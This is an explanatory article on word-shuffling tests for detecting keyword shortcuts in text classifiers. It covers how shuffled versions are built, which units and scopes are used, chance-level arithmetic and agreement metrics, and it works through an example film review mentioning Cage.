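# Word shuffling as a test for keyword shortcuts in text classifiers

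## What is a keyword shortcut, and why shuffle words to find one?

Word shuffling is a test for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. An experimenter puts the words of a text in random order, runs the classifier again and checks whether the label has changed. Experimenters use this crude test because a classifier can score well without taking account of what its texts say. If most of the training reviews that mention a certain actor are negative, the classifier may learn to rely on his name, which is a keyword shortcut. Shuffling keeps the name but turns the review into apparent nonsense, so if the label stays the same, it appears not to have depended on the review's meaning.

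### From text to label

A text classifier assigns a probability to each label and predicts the label with the highest probability. As *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) describes it, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into a list of numbers, and a function with adjustable parameters maps those numbers to a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to minimize the average error on labelled examples. It doesn't distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones, so the classifier can learn any pattern that lowers the error.

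Some of those patterns lie in the words and some in their arrangement. The lexical content of a text is what its words convey individually, in any order. Its compositional meaning is what it says because of how the words combine, including who did what to whom and what the writer denies. "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have the same lexical content but describe different payments. A bag-of-words model, which takes as input only which words occur and how often, must give both sentences the same label. Such models were once common, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that the first layer of a modern transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) still works much like one, with a code for each word's position added. A transformer therefore has access to word order, but a given classifier may not use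 it.

### Keywords and shortcuts

A keyword is a word or fixed phrase whose presence moves the classifier towards one label. Some keywords are good evidence for the label, like "dreadful" in a film review. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not be expected to do so when conditions change, such as when the reviews come from another site or decade. A keyword shortcut is a keyword that is unreliable in this way.

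Other definitions exist, and Yang and colleagues complain that none is uniform. They call a set of tokens a shortcut if it makes up at most half of a text, the classifier gives those tokens alone the same label as the whole text, and that label is wrong. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls a keyword a shortcut when its superficial link to a label results in a false prediction. Requiring an error is a problem because a shortcut mostly produces correct answers as long as new texts resemble the training set. For this reason, *MASKER* (2020), which treats over-reliance on keywords as a form of shortcut learning, concedes that the bias is not always harmful. A classifier that calls a hostile review negative because of an actor's name is correct, but relying on the name will cause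 errors on other texts, and a useful test should detect that reliance before it does.

Single words are the simplest shortcuts. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also lists synonyms, whole categories of words such as city names, writing styles and topics. But a single word can be enough to mislead a classifier. Zhou and colleagues inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on these reviews. Its accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on test reviews with the pattern reversed.

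Actors' names make a more natural cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tied one actor's name to praise and another's to criticism in only 0.3% of a set of film reviews, then trained the small language model GPT-2 on the set. The classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the name tied to criticism. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name tied to praise. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every review with a misleading name wrong. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds on the same protocol but cautions that names, unlike neutral tokens, may carry associations from the model's pretraining, so some of the bias for or against an actor could predate the planted pattern.

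A cue this rare can matter outside this set-up too. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure a data set's bias by its magnitude (how far the labels of examples with a given feature differ from the labels overall) and its prevalence (the share of examples that contain a strongly biased feature). They found that both were lower in real data than in benchmarks built to be biased. A name that appears in only a few reviews, nearly all of them negative, has high magnitude and low prevalence.

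### Why counting is not enough

Counting which words go with which labels can reveal possible shortcuts in a dataset, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on that data relies on them. MNLI, for example, is a large collection of sentence pairs that a model must sort by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI the word "never" goes with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high with the word as without it.

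To test whether classifiers rely on features that correlate with a label, Ravuru and Srivastava picked ten such features in MNLI and had a language model rewrite examples to remove the feature while keeping the correct label the same. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. The procedure confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. One combination ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second) had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither model relied on it. Both classifiers had the same training data, so counts from that data could not have predicted where they would differ. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measurement does not fully isolate each feature. A rewrite changes more than its target, and where several features occurred together, the rewriting removed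 them jointly, so each measured effect is an upper bound on what the single feature contributes.

Testing for a keyword shortcut requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input made to see how the prediction responds. The original text and its altered version form a counterfactual pair. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts such tests into invariance tests, which change something that should be irrelevant to the label, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Swapping an actor's name, for example, is an invariance test. Shuffling fits neither description well because it leaves the suspected keyword unchanged but scrambles the words around it, and the altered text may have no correct label.

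### Which words count as spurious?

Even if an intervention shows that a classifier relies on a word, whether that is a fault depends on the word. Researchers disagree about which words a classifier should not rely on.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that every correlation between a single feature and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, this means *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every word *x*ᵢ. Even "amazing" should carry no information about a review's sentiment by itself, because a competent speaker knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically. On this view, the word predicts praise in real reviews because reviewers use it more often to praise than with negation or sarcasm.

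Gardner and colleagues also show how easily such correlations arise. If a person assembles a data set from a perfectly balanced source but discards a share *r* of the negative texts that contain "amazing" and draws again, the probability of a positive label given the word rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if the person discards half of them. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower it. Models also respond to such correlations. When Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI (an older collection of the same kind as MNLI), the words most strongly correlated with a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least correlated ones did. They add that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in context.

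Gardner and colleagues grant that exploiting "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, goes further and distinguishes a feature that is informative about the label from a feature on which the label depends. In a data set whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with praise. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

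Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a word can predict a label without affecting it, or affect the label without predicting it. Each sentence consists of a target ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. If reviewers like pizza, the target predicts the sentiment without affecting it. If exactly half the sentences in each class contain a negation, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment alone, yet changing either one flips the label. Real text almost never has that balance, so a definition based on correlation would count nearly every word as a shortcut. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that a film review's sentiment should not vary with the identity of the actors. He also points out a gap in his own criterion, which gives no reason to be more suspicious of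 "wasn't" than of "delicious", though negation is the classic example of a suspected shortcut.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, have a way of dealing with negation. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits took the feature's place.
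- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

A director's name such as "Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to label the sentence but can't label the sentence from it alone. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so they call both features spurious, but they want a model to ignore the name and to combine "not" with its context. The scores are averages, so a feature that is usually irrelevant can still matter in a particular sentence. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", for example, the film title decides the sentiment.

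Irrelevant words and relevant words such as "not" need different tests. If a word is irrelevant, an experimenter can swap it and check that the prediction stays the same. Swapping "not" should change the prediction, so a change isn't evidence against the model, and the experimenter must instead keep the word and vary its surroundings. But new surroundings can add difficulties of their own. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the paired sentences shared most of their words, but the first sentence did not entail the second. The model scored 56.2% on one set and 93.6% on the other, apparently because the lower-scoring set contained constructions that were rare in training. Shuffling is appealing partly because it varies a word's surroundings without adding new words.

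Eisenstein's position is more workable for a test of shortcuts. If every predictive word is spurious by definition, then any classifier that relies on keywords relies on a shortcut. Once some words are legitimate evidence, showing that a classifier relies on keywords is not enough to show that it relies on a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava treat sentiment words as legitimate because writers use them to express what the label records. They tested thirteen word features in two collections of film reviews and classified none as an exploited shortcut. This result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment words, since a rewrite that has to preserve the sentiment will presumably replace one word of praise with another.

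### A review with all three ingredients

Suppose a classifier's training data associated the name Cage with negative reviews, and the classifier is given the positive review "Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags".

The name is the shortcut. It predicted a negative label in training, but there is no reason to expect it to do so in reviews of his other films, or in reviews by people who like him. "Dull" and "drags" are legitimate lexical evidence because their meanings make them usually occur in complaints, including in other collections of reviews. They are misleading in this sentence because its positive meaning comes from composition, the way the words combine. "Not" applies to "dull" and "never" applies to "drags", and a reader who misses either connection gets the review wrong.

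One random order of the same ten words is "drags the not Cage never plot here dull is and". Suppose the classifier mistakenly labels the original review negative and also labels the scrambled version negative, so shuffling the words has not changed its prediction.

### The argument behind the test

Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) found in *ShufText* that predictions often survive shuffling. They took high accuracy on shuffled text to imply that a model relies on keywords and has not learned sentence structure or meaning. Kuang and colleagues give a compatible reason for shuffling, which is that meaning depends on the position of words, while a one-word spurious feature does not. Concluding from this that a particular shortcut produced the prediction requires four premises.

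1. The shortcut survives shuffling in the form the model uses.
2. The meaning does not survive.
3. Nothing else that could carry the prediction survives.
4. The model treats the shortcut in scrambled text as it does in normal text.

Conclusion: a surviving prediction is due to the shortcut.

In the example, premise 1 requires the shuffled review to keep "Cage" in whatever form the classifier responds to. If the classifier responds to the name only at the start of a review, or only as part of a longer phrase, then that position or phrase must be preserved too. Premise 2 requires that the shuffled words no longer convey that Cage is not dull and that the plot does not drag. Premise 3 covers whatever else might push the classifier towards "negative", including the words "dull" and "drags" and non-word features such as the length of the text. Premise 4 requires the name to have the same influence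 on the classifier's output among shuffled words as it has in a proper sentence.

The argument works by elimination. If the meaning is gone and nothing else could produce the label, only the shortcut can explain the label on the scrambled text, and premise 1 guarantees that the shortcut is present there. Premise 4 then extends this finding to the original review, which is the text we want to classify.

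## How is a shuffled version of a text made?

All four premises depend on how the experimenter scrambles the text. Shuffling whole words keeps "Cage" intact, but shuffling pieces of words may split it. A random order also sometimes leaves "not dull" unchanged. Researchers make these choices differently, so two experiments on "shuffled text" can test different things.

### The basic procedure

The following steps turn one text into several shuffled versions:

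1. Split the text into words, usually at the spaces.
2. Choose the unit to move: a word, a piece of a word, an n-gram (a block of n neighbouring words) or a phrase.
3. Choose the scope, which is the stretch of text within which units may move. It can be a sentence, the whole document or one field of an input that has two.
4. Mark whatever must stay in place, such as the final full stop or a suspected keyword.
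5. Draw a random permutation (a reordering) of the other units, with every order equally likely.
6. Compare the result with the original and draw again if the two are identical. Some experimenters apply a stricter rule here.
7. Join the units back into a text with normal spacing.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with several random seeds and record them. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so anyone who has it can reproduce the same order.

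Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, split one sentence at its spaces, shuffled the words, left the closing punctuation in place, and reshuffled if the order had not changed. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds because a prediction can stay the same under one random order and change under another. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 shuffled versions of every sentence pair.

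If texts are shuffled with the same seed, all those of the same length undergo the same rearrangement, which a model in training might learn to reverse. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, at first used one seed to shuffle all the text from which RoBERTa models initially learn language. Varying the seeds made little difference on most tasks (after further training on MNLI, accuracy was 82.9% with varied seeds and 82.6% with one seed). A classifier that has only seen ordinary text has no chance to learn the rearrangement, but varied seeds are still safer. With a single seed, the first word of every ten-word review moves to the same place, and in many reviews that word might be the actor's name.

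### Which units should move?

Some tokens are only pieces of words, so it matters whether the experimenter shuffles the text before or after the software splits it into tokens. Suppose the software splits "drags" into "drag" and "s". If the experimenter shuffles first, the two pieces stay side by side and the classifier still receives "drags". If the experimenter shuffles afterward, the "s" may end up after "Cage", and the text loses one of its words as well as its order. If the prediction then changes, the experimenter can't tell which loss was responsible.

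In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) compared word-level and subword-level shuffling by training small language models on shuffled sentences from books. They then examined the models' codes for token positions. After word-level shuffling, these codes still reflected how far apart two positions were, partly because the pieces of each word had stayed in sequence. The pattern was weaker but still present after subword-level shuffling. Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so sentence length gives a model a faint clue about order. The pattern vanished when the experimenters mixed the tokens of the whole corpus and kept only the sentence lengths.

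The damage from subword-level shuffling also varies by language. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on ten European languages. Text was harder to predict after subword-level shuffling than after word-level shuffling, especially in the Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to break into more pieces. Their example is Czech "maluje" ("paints"), which a tokenizer might cut into "ma" and "luje". Word-level shuffling is the better choice for testing keyword shortcuts because subword-level shuffling can break up the keywords being tested.

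Even deciding what counts as a whole word is not always easy. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, by Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), includes a film review with the word "won't", which their software split into "wo" and "n't". When they shuffled the review, "n't" ended up several words away from its verb. Splitting at the spaces would have kept "won't" whole. Neither method keeps a two-word name together, so "Nicolas" and "Cage" will usually separate unless the experimenter joins them beforehand.

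Joining can also extend to whole noun phrases. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) used language software to find simple noun phrases and kept each one together when shuffling. They wanted to know what models need in order to learn the meanings of verbs, and the number of noun phrases around a verb is a clue to its meaning. They compared this version with ordinary word shuffling, but expected few differences because their text was speech to children, which rarely contains long noun phrases. In the Cage review, "the plot" would become one unit and the other eight words would move singly. Comparing this version with an ordinary word shuffle tests whether the classifier needs noun phrases intact.

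### How far may they move?

Most of these experimenters shuffle the words within each sentence separately. Shuffling a whole multi-sentence review also mixes words from different sentences, so a "not" from the first can end up beside an adjective from the last. This removes information about which words were in the same sentence, as well as about their order.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues measured how shuffling words over a wider scope affects accuracy. Besides the models trained on sentences with shuffled words, they trained one on text whose words they had shuffled across blocks of up to 512 tokens. After further training on ordinary MNLI examples, it reached 77.6%, compared with 82.6% for the model trained on words shuffled within sentences. On RTE, a much smaller set of sentence pairs, the block-shuffled model reached 56.1% and the sentence-shuffled model 68.5%. Because these models had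 to learn from the scrambled text, their scores indicate what information each kind of shuffling leaves available, but not which part of it an ordinary classifier uses.

When an input has two fields, as in MNLI, the experimenter can shuffle the first sentence, the second or both. Pham and colleagues shuffled only one sentence to see how shuffled words interact with an unchanged context. *UnNatural Language Inference* shuffled both sentences separately, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, also shuffle each field separately. Pooling the words of both fields before shuffling would be a poor design because it would also change which words the two sentences share, and a classifier may rely on that overlap.

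### What should stay fixed?

A classifier might respond to a full stop in the middle of a scrambled sentence, so Pham and colleagues kept the final punctuation mark in place. Mayer Martins and colleagues removed all punctuation and put every word in lower case, because commas, brackets and quotation marks also reveal where a word used to stand. In the Cage review, however, lower case turns the actor's name into the noun "cage". An experimenter who changes capitals or punctuation should make the same changes to the unshuffled text, so that the two members of the counterfactual pair differ only in word order.

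The experimenter can shuffle the suspected keyword along with the other words or keep it in place. Shuffling it tests whether the keyword has its effect anywhere in the text, while keeping it in place tests whether the effect survives when only the surrounding words move. If "Cage" stays first, the other nine words can take 362,880 orders. If the classifier labels the text "negative" when the name stays first but not when it moves, the name's position matters. An experimenter who only ran the version where the name moves would miss this, and might wrongly conclude that the name has no influence.

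### How much order survives by chance?

A random order can keep parts of the original by chance. The ten words of "Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags" have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Counting "not dull" as one unit leaves nine units, so the phrase stays intact in 9! = 362,880 orders, or 1 in 10. Counting "never drags" as a unit too leaves eight units, so both phrases stay intact in 8! = 40,320 orders, or 1 in 90.

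The same reasoning works for any text of *n* different words. A given pair of neighbours stays intact in (*n* − 1)!/*n*! = 1/*n* of the orders. The text has *n* − 1 such pairs, so an average of (*n* − 1)/*n* pairs stay intact. For the Cage review, that is an average of 0.9 pairs out of the original nine. Repeated words change these values a little, since either copy of "the" can stand before "plot".

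On average, close to one pair of adjacent words survives shuffling at almost any length, from 0.67 pairs in a text of three words to 0.99 in a text of 100. But each pair is much more likely to survive in a short text, with a 1 in 3 chance in the three-word text and a 1 in 100 chance in the 100-word text. Ravishankar and colleagues noticed the same effect in their data, where short sentences often kept some of their original pairs. If a classifier's predictions stay the same after shuffling more often on short reviews than on long ones, part of the reason may be that shuffling changed the short reviews less.

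The three-word review "not bad actually" has six possible word orders, two of which contain "not bad". One is the original, and the other, "actually not bad", expresses the same opinion.

Shuffling can also create phrases that were not in the original. In the Cage review, "never dull" is as likely to appear as "not dull", so one of the two appears in 1 of 5 orders. "Cage drags" appears in 1 of 10. A single shuffled version is therefore weak evidence about any one text. In 100 random versions, "not dull" will remain in about ten, and the experimenter can compare the classifier's outputs on those ten with the rest.

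### Which orders should the experimenter reject?

Rejecting only the original order makes almost no difference for a ten-word text, because it excludes just one of about 3.6 million possible orders. Stricter rules exclude more. They are easy to confuse because one restricts a word's position and another restricts which words can be next to it.

*UnNatural Language Inference* required every word to leave its original position, and Sinha, Jia and colleagues adopted the same rule. Ten different words can be arranged in 1,334,961 ways that satisfy it. Both papers give the number of permitted orders as (*n* − 1)!, which is too low, at 362,880 for ten words. The rule can leave phrases intact, because a phrase can move as a whole. For the Cage review, it raises the average number of surviving pairs from 0.9 to 0.99. For "not bad actually", the only permitted orders are "bad actually not" and "actually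 not bad", and each keeps one of the two original pairs.

Gupta and colleagues shuffled repeatedly until no original pair of neighbouring words remained. For ten different words, about 40% of the possible orders (1,468,457) meet this rule, so a plain shuffle of a ten-word review has about a 60% chance of keeping at least one original pair. The version "drags the not Cage never plot here dull is and" meets the rule about pairs but fails the rule about positions, because "not" is still the third word.

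The rule about neighbours is more useful for testing whether a classifier needs "not dull" and "never drags", but it can't prevent new phrases such as "never dull". Neither rule works well on very short texts, which have few permitted orders. *UnNatural Language Inference* excluded sentence pairs in which either sentence had five words or fewer, because such short sentences could not produce 100 different versions. Five different words have only 44 permitted orders, while six have 265. Pham and colleagues used only sentences of more than three tokens. Such exclusions are reasonable, but the results then don't cover one-line reviews such as "not bad actually".

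### Graded shuffling

A full shuffle destroys nearly all of a text's word order. Graded shuffles destroy less of it, which helps show how much word order a classifier needs.

The most common variant is n-gram shuffling, which moves blocks of *n* neighbouring words but keeps the word order within each block. With *n* = 1, it is ordinary word shuffling. Larger blocks leave longer stretches of text intact, so if a prediction changes at *n* = 1 but not at *n* = 3, the classifier may be using short phrases. For the table, the Cage review is divided into consecutive blocks starting at its first word, and the averages include the original order.

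| Block length | Blocks | Possible orders | Original pairs that survive, out of 9 | "Not dull" survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten single words | 3,628,800 | 0.9 | in 1 of 10 |
| 2 | Cage is / not dull / here and / the plot / never drags | 120 | 5.8 | always |
| 3 | Cage is not / dull here and / the plot never / drags | 24 | 6.75 | in 1 of 4 |
| 4 | Cage is not dull / here and the plot / never drags | 6 | 7.67 | always |

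The averages follow from the earlier arithmetic. With *m* blocks, the 10 − *m* pairs inside blocks always survive, and each of the *m* − 1 pairs that straddle a boundary survives in 1/*m* of the orders. The averages rise steadily with block length, but the last column does not, because blocks of two keep "not dull" together and blocks of three split it. An experimenter who looked only at this review might conclude that the classifier copes better with shorter blocks, when the difference comes from where the cuts fall.

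Choosing the cuts at random avoids this problem over many texts. Sinha, Jia and colleagues pick a random starting point, join the next *n* words into a block and repeat until no more blocks fit. They then shuffle the blocks and the leftover single words. They compared a million shuffled sentences with the originals using BLEU, a score of overlapping word sequences in which 1 means identical. For sequences of up to four words, the average score was 0.04 with single-word shuffling and 0.23, 0.41 and 0.55 with blocks of two, three and four. For sequences of up to two words, the score rose from 0.49 with single-word shuffling to 0.82 with blocks of three, then fell to 0.81 with blocks of four, presumably because longer blocks leave more single words.

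Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, extended the block length to seven. They measured how much the shuffle changed the numbers that BERT computes for each word, rather than its effect on predicted labels. Shuffling small blocks changed the numbers from the early layers onwards, while shuffling large blocks had little effect until the deeper layers. This suggests that the deeper layers draw on longer stretches of text. A predicted label may depend on short or long stretches, so it is worth testing several block lengths.

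Shuffling inside blocks does the reverse, keeping the blocks in order and moving words only within them. Dividing the Cage review after "here" gives two halves of five words, each with 120 possible orders, for a total of 14,400 combinations. "Not dull" stays intact in 1 of 5 combinations. The method tests whether a classifier depends on the exact order of words or only on their rough location. It would suit a long review that praises the acting at the start and criticizes the plot at the end, because the criticism would stay at the end.

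Mayer Martins and colleagues replace these steps with a continuous dial called the Mallows model. It measures the distance *d* between an order and the original by the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would restore the original. The probability of each order is then proportional to e^(−θ*d*), where the experimenter sets θ:

- At θ = 0, all orders are equally likely, as in ordinary shuffling.
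- At large positive values, most words stay near their original places. At θ = 1, an order one swap away is 37% as likely as the original.
- At negative values, the text tends towards its exact reverse, which for ten words is 45 swaps away.

A shuffled text can be close to the original in word order and still differ a lot in meaning. Swapping two adjacent words turns "Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags" into "Cage is dull not here and the plot never drags", where the negation no longer applies to "dull".

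### Swapping phrases

The methods above all ignore grammar, so they can't distinguish a classifier that responds to phrases from one that responds to any familiar sequence of words. Alleman and colleagues addressed this by swapping two whole phrases in a sentence. As a control, they swapped two word sequences of the same lengths that were not phrases.

For the Cage review, the experimenter could swap "is not dull here" with "never drags". The result, "Cage never drags and the plot is not dull here", is grammatical and still positive. A matched control swaps "here and the plot" with "Cage is", which gives "here and the plot not dull Cage is never drags". Both swaps move a four-word stretch and a two-word stretch, and both keep six of the nine original pairs of adjacent words, including "not dull" and "never drags". They differ mainly in whether they respect phrase boundaries. If the classifier's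 answer changes only for the control, the number of displaced words can't explain the change.

Alleman and colleagues found that exchanging phrases changed BERT's internal numbers less than the matched exchange did. They also swapped single neighbouring words, either within a phrase ("plot the" for "the plot") or across a phrase boundary ("never plot" for "plot never"). Swaps across a boundary changed the numbers more. This difference could have arisen without any sensitivity to grammar, because words in the same phrase often occur together, but it remained when they controlled for this statistically.

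Pham and colleagues used a simpler method that keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. They swapped two random nouns, so that a question about whether smoking marijuana causes lung cancer became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" This tests whether the classifier's output depends on who does what to whom, without scrambled grammar that could itself affect the output. It would be a poor test on the Cage review, because swapping "Cage" and "plot" leaves the opinion positive. The experimenter has to choose texts in which the swap should change the label.

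### What label does a shuffled text have?

The experimenter must also decide what counts as a correct answer for a shuffled text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis keep the original labels, so accuracy on shuffled text measures how many labels a classifier can recover without the word order. This depends partly on the data set. If most negative reviews contain words like "dull", a classifier can score high on shuffled reviews even if it doesn't rely on a keyword shortcut.

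Gupta and colleagues argue that a shuffled text has no correct label. A scrambled second sentence in MNLI neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and they say it can't be neutral either because it isn't a sentence. Crowd workers judged 94% of their shuffled texts incomprehensible, and 8% of the originals. Without a correct label, the experimenter can only compare the classifier's answers on the shuffled and original texts, which tests whether the classifier depends on word order.

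The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the Cage review, which the classifier in the earlier example wrongly called negative both times. Judged against the original label, the second answer is an error, which could look like a sign that shuffling hurt the classifier. Comparing the two answers shows no change. Pham and colleagues avoided this conflict by testing only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before shuffling, so every changed answer was also an error. This excluded the classifier's original mistakes, where a misleading shortcut would show up most clearly.

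A third approach gives the classifier a way to reject scrambled text, sometimes through an existing label. When the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, Pham and colleagues treat "not duplicate" as the rejection. *UnNatural Language Inference* considers two possible responses to scrambled sentence pairs, the label "neutral" and equal probabilities for all three labels. A film review classifier with only the labels "positive" and "negative" has no such option, so it must pick one even for gibberish.

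The experimenter can instead train the classifier to recognize scrambled text. Gupta and colleagues report that models can learn to reject such input without becoming less accurate on ordinary text. *UnNatural Language Inference* trains RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the existing labels when the words are out of order, rather than adding a new label. Before this training, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.4% of the MNLI examples. Afterwards the figure was 32.8%, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91%. This training tests whether a model can learn to detect scrambled word order, but it produces a different classifier, whose answers can't show whether the original one relied on Cage's name.

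## What does the comparison between original and shuffled text measure?

After shuffling, an experimenter has two predictions for each text, and the usual measures for comparing them can give quite different figures for the same set of predictions. None of these measures isolates the effect of the suspected keywords, because the keywords are present in both versions of the text. To measure that effect, the experimenter has to change the keywords.

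### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy on shuffled text is the share of shuffled texts for which the classifier predicts the original text's correct label. The same-prediction rate is the share whose predicted label stays the same after shuffling, whether or not it is correct. Gupta and colleagues call this rate agreement and compute it over all their test texts. Taware and colleagues compute it only over texts that the classifier labelled correctly before shuffling, so it equals accuracy on the shuffled versions of those texts.

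Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly. After shuffling, 810 of the 900 keep their correct label, and 40 of the 100 mistakes become correct. Accuracy on the shuffled reviews is then 85%. The same-prediction rate over all reviews is 87%, because 60 of the mistakes also kept their label. Among the reviews labeled correctly before shuffling, the same-prediction rate is 90%.

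When only those reviews are tested, accuracy starts at 100%, so shuffling can only lower it, and the results leave out the 40 reviews on which shuffling helped. Each classifier is also tested on a different set of reviews. In Taware and colleagues' experiment, BERT labelled 92.5% of the film reviews correctly and an LSTM (an older type of neural network) 80.3%, so BERT's same-prediction rate presumably covers some harder reviews that the LSTM's rate leaves out.

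With many shuffled versions of each text, there are more ways to summarize. Sinha and colleagues, in *UnNatural Language Inference*, computed for each sentence pair the share of its 100 versions that received the correct label. For a RoBERTa model that scored 90.6% on normal MNLI pairs, they reported several summaries of these shares:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one correct version | 98.7% |
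| Pairs with more than a third of versions correct | 79.4% |
| Average share correct, for pairs the model first got right | 70.7% |
| Average share correct, for pairs it first got wrong but got right in at least one version | 38.3% |

Combining the last two rows gives an average accuracy of roughly 67% on shuffled pairs. The top row alone would mislead a reader into thinking that shuffling had improved the model. The last two rows are more useful because they can be compared with a bag-of-words model, which gives every version of a text the same label. Such a model would score 100% on pairs it first got right and 0% on pairs it first got wrong. RoBERTa's scores match neither figure, so its label depends on word order in many pairs.

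### What would chance produce?

Random guessing would score higher than 98.7%. Someone who guessed among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, since the probability of missing every time is (2/3)^100. The same guesser would be right on more than a third of the versions for about 48% of the pairs, which is the chance level for the 79.4%.

For a single shuffled version of each text, Gupta and colleagues use 33.3% as the chance level with three labels and 50% with two. Pham and colleagues build the chance level into a word-order sensitivity score:

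*s* = (100 − *p*)/(100 − *b*)

Here *p* is the accuracy on shuffled versions of texts that the classifier labeled correctly before shuffling, and *b* is the chance level, both in percent. A score of 0 means shuffling changed no labels, and a score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance. On film reviews, *p* was 84.04 and *b* was 50, so the score was 0.32.

This correction matters when comparing tasks with different numbers of labels. After shuffling, Taware and colleagues' BERT kept 83.0% of its correct labels on film reviews, which have two labels, but only 66.5% on questions sorted into six types. With chance levels of 50% and 16.7%, the formula gives 0.34 for the reviews and 0.40 for the questions, so much of the apparent difference comes from the number of labels.

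These chance levels assume that all labels are equally common. Suppose a classifier calls 90% of reviews negative, both in their original form and when shuffled. If its two answers to each review were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reviews. An observed rate of 91% is then only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In general, the chance level is the sum, over all labels, of the share of originals given that label times the share of shuffled texts given it.

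Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by removing texts from the larger class until the classes were equal. But a classifier can score at chance level on a balanced set without guessing. On CoLA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, accuracy fell to 50.7% after shuffling because the models labelled most of the scrambled sentences unacceptable, which is the right response. A table counting each combination of labels before and after shuffling would distinguish this behaviour from guessing, and it takes no extra work to produce.

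The same reasoning may explain the 32.8% that Sinha and colleagues' model scored after training on scrambled text. If the model had guessed randomly, it would have labeled at least one version correctly for nearly 100% of pairs. It therefore probably gave almost all shuffled pairs the same label, which was correct for about a third of them.

### From labels to probabilities

A label changes only when the classifier's probability crosses a threshold. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the label stays the same, but if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label flips. Recording the change in probability for each pair of original and shuffled texts captures the size of the change, which comparing labels can miss.

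Another way to express the change is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the outcome. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60. In log-odds, the fall from 0.99 to 0.51 is 4.56, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is 0.08.

The probabilities for the original and shuffled text must refer to the same label. Several of these experiments instead report confidence, the probability of whichever label the classifier predicts. Confidence is worth reporting, but it can't replace the paired change, because a classifier that switches from 95% "negative" to 95% "positive" is equally confident both times. On CoLA, the average confidence of Pham and colleagues' models rose from 0.93 to 0.95 after shuffling, while their accuracy fell by half.

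### The effect of the shortcut

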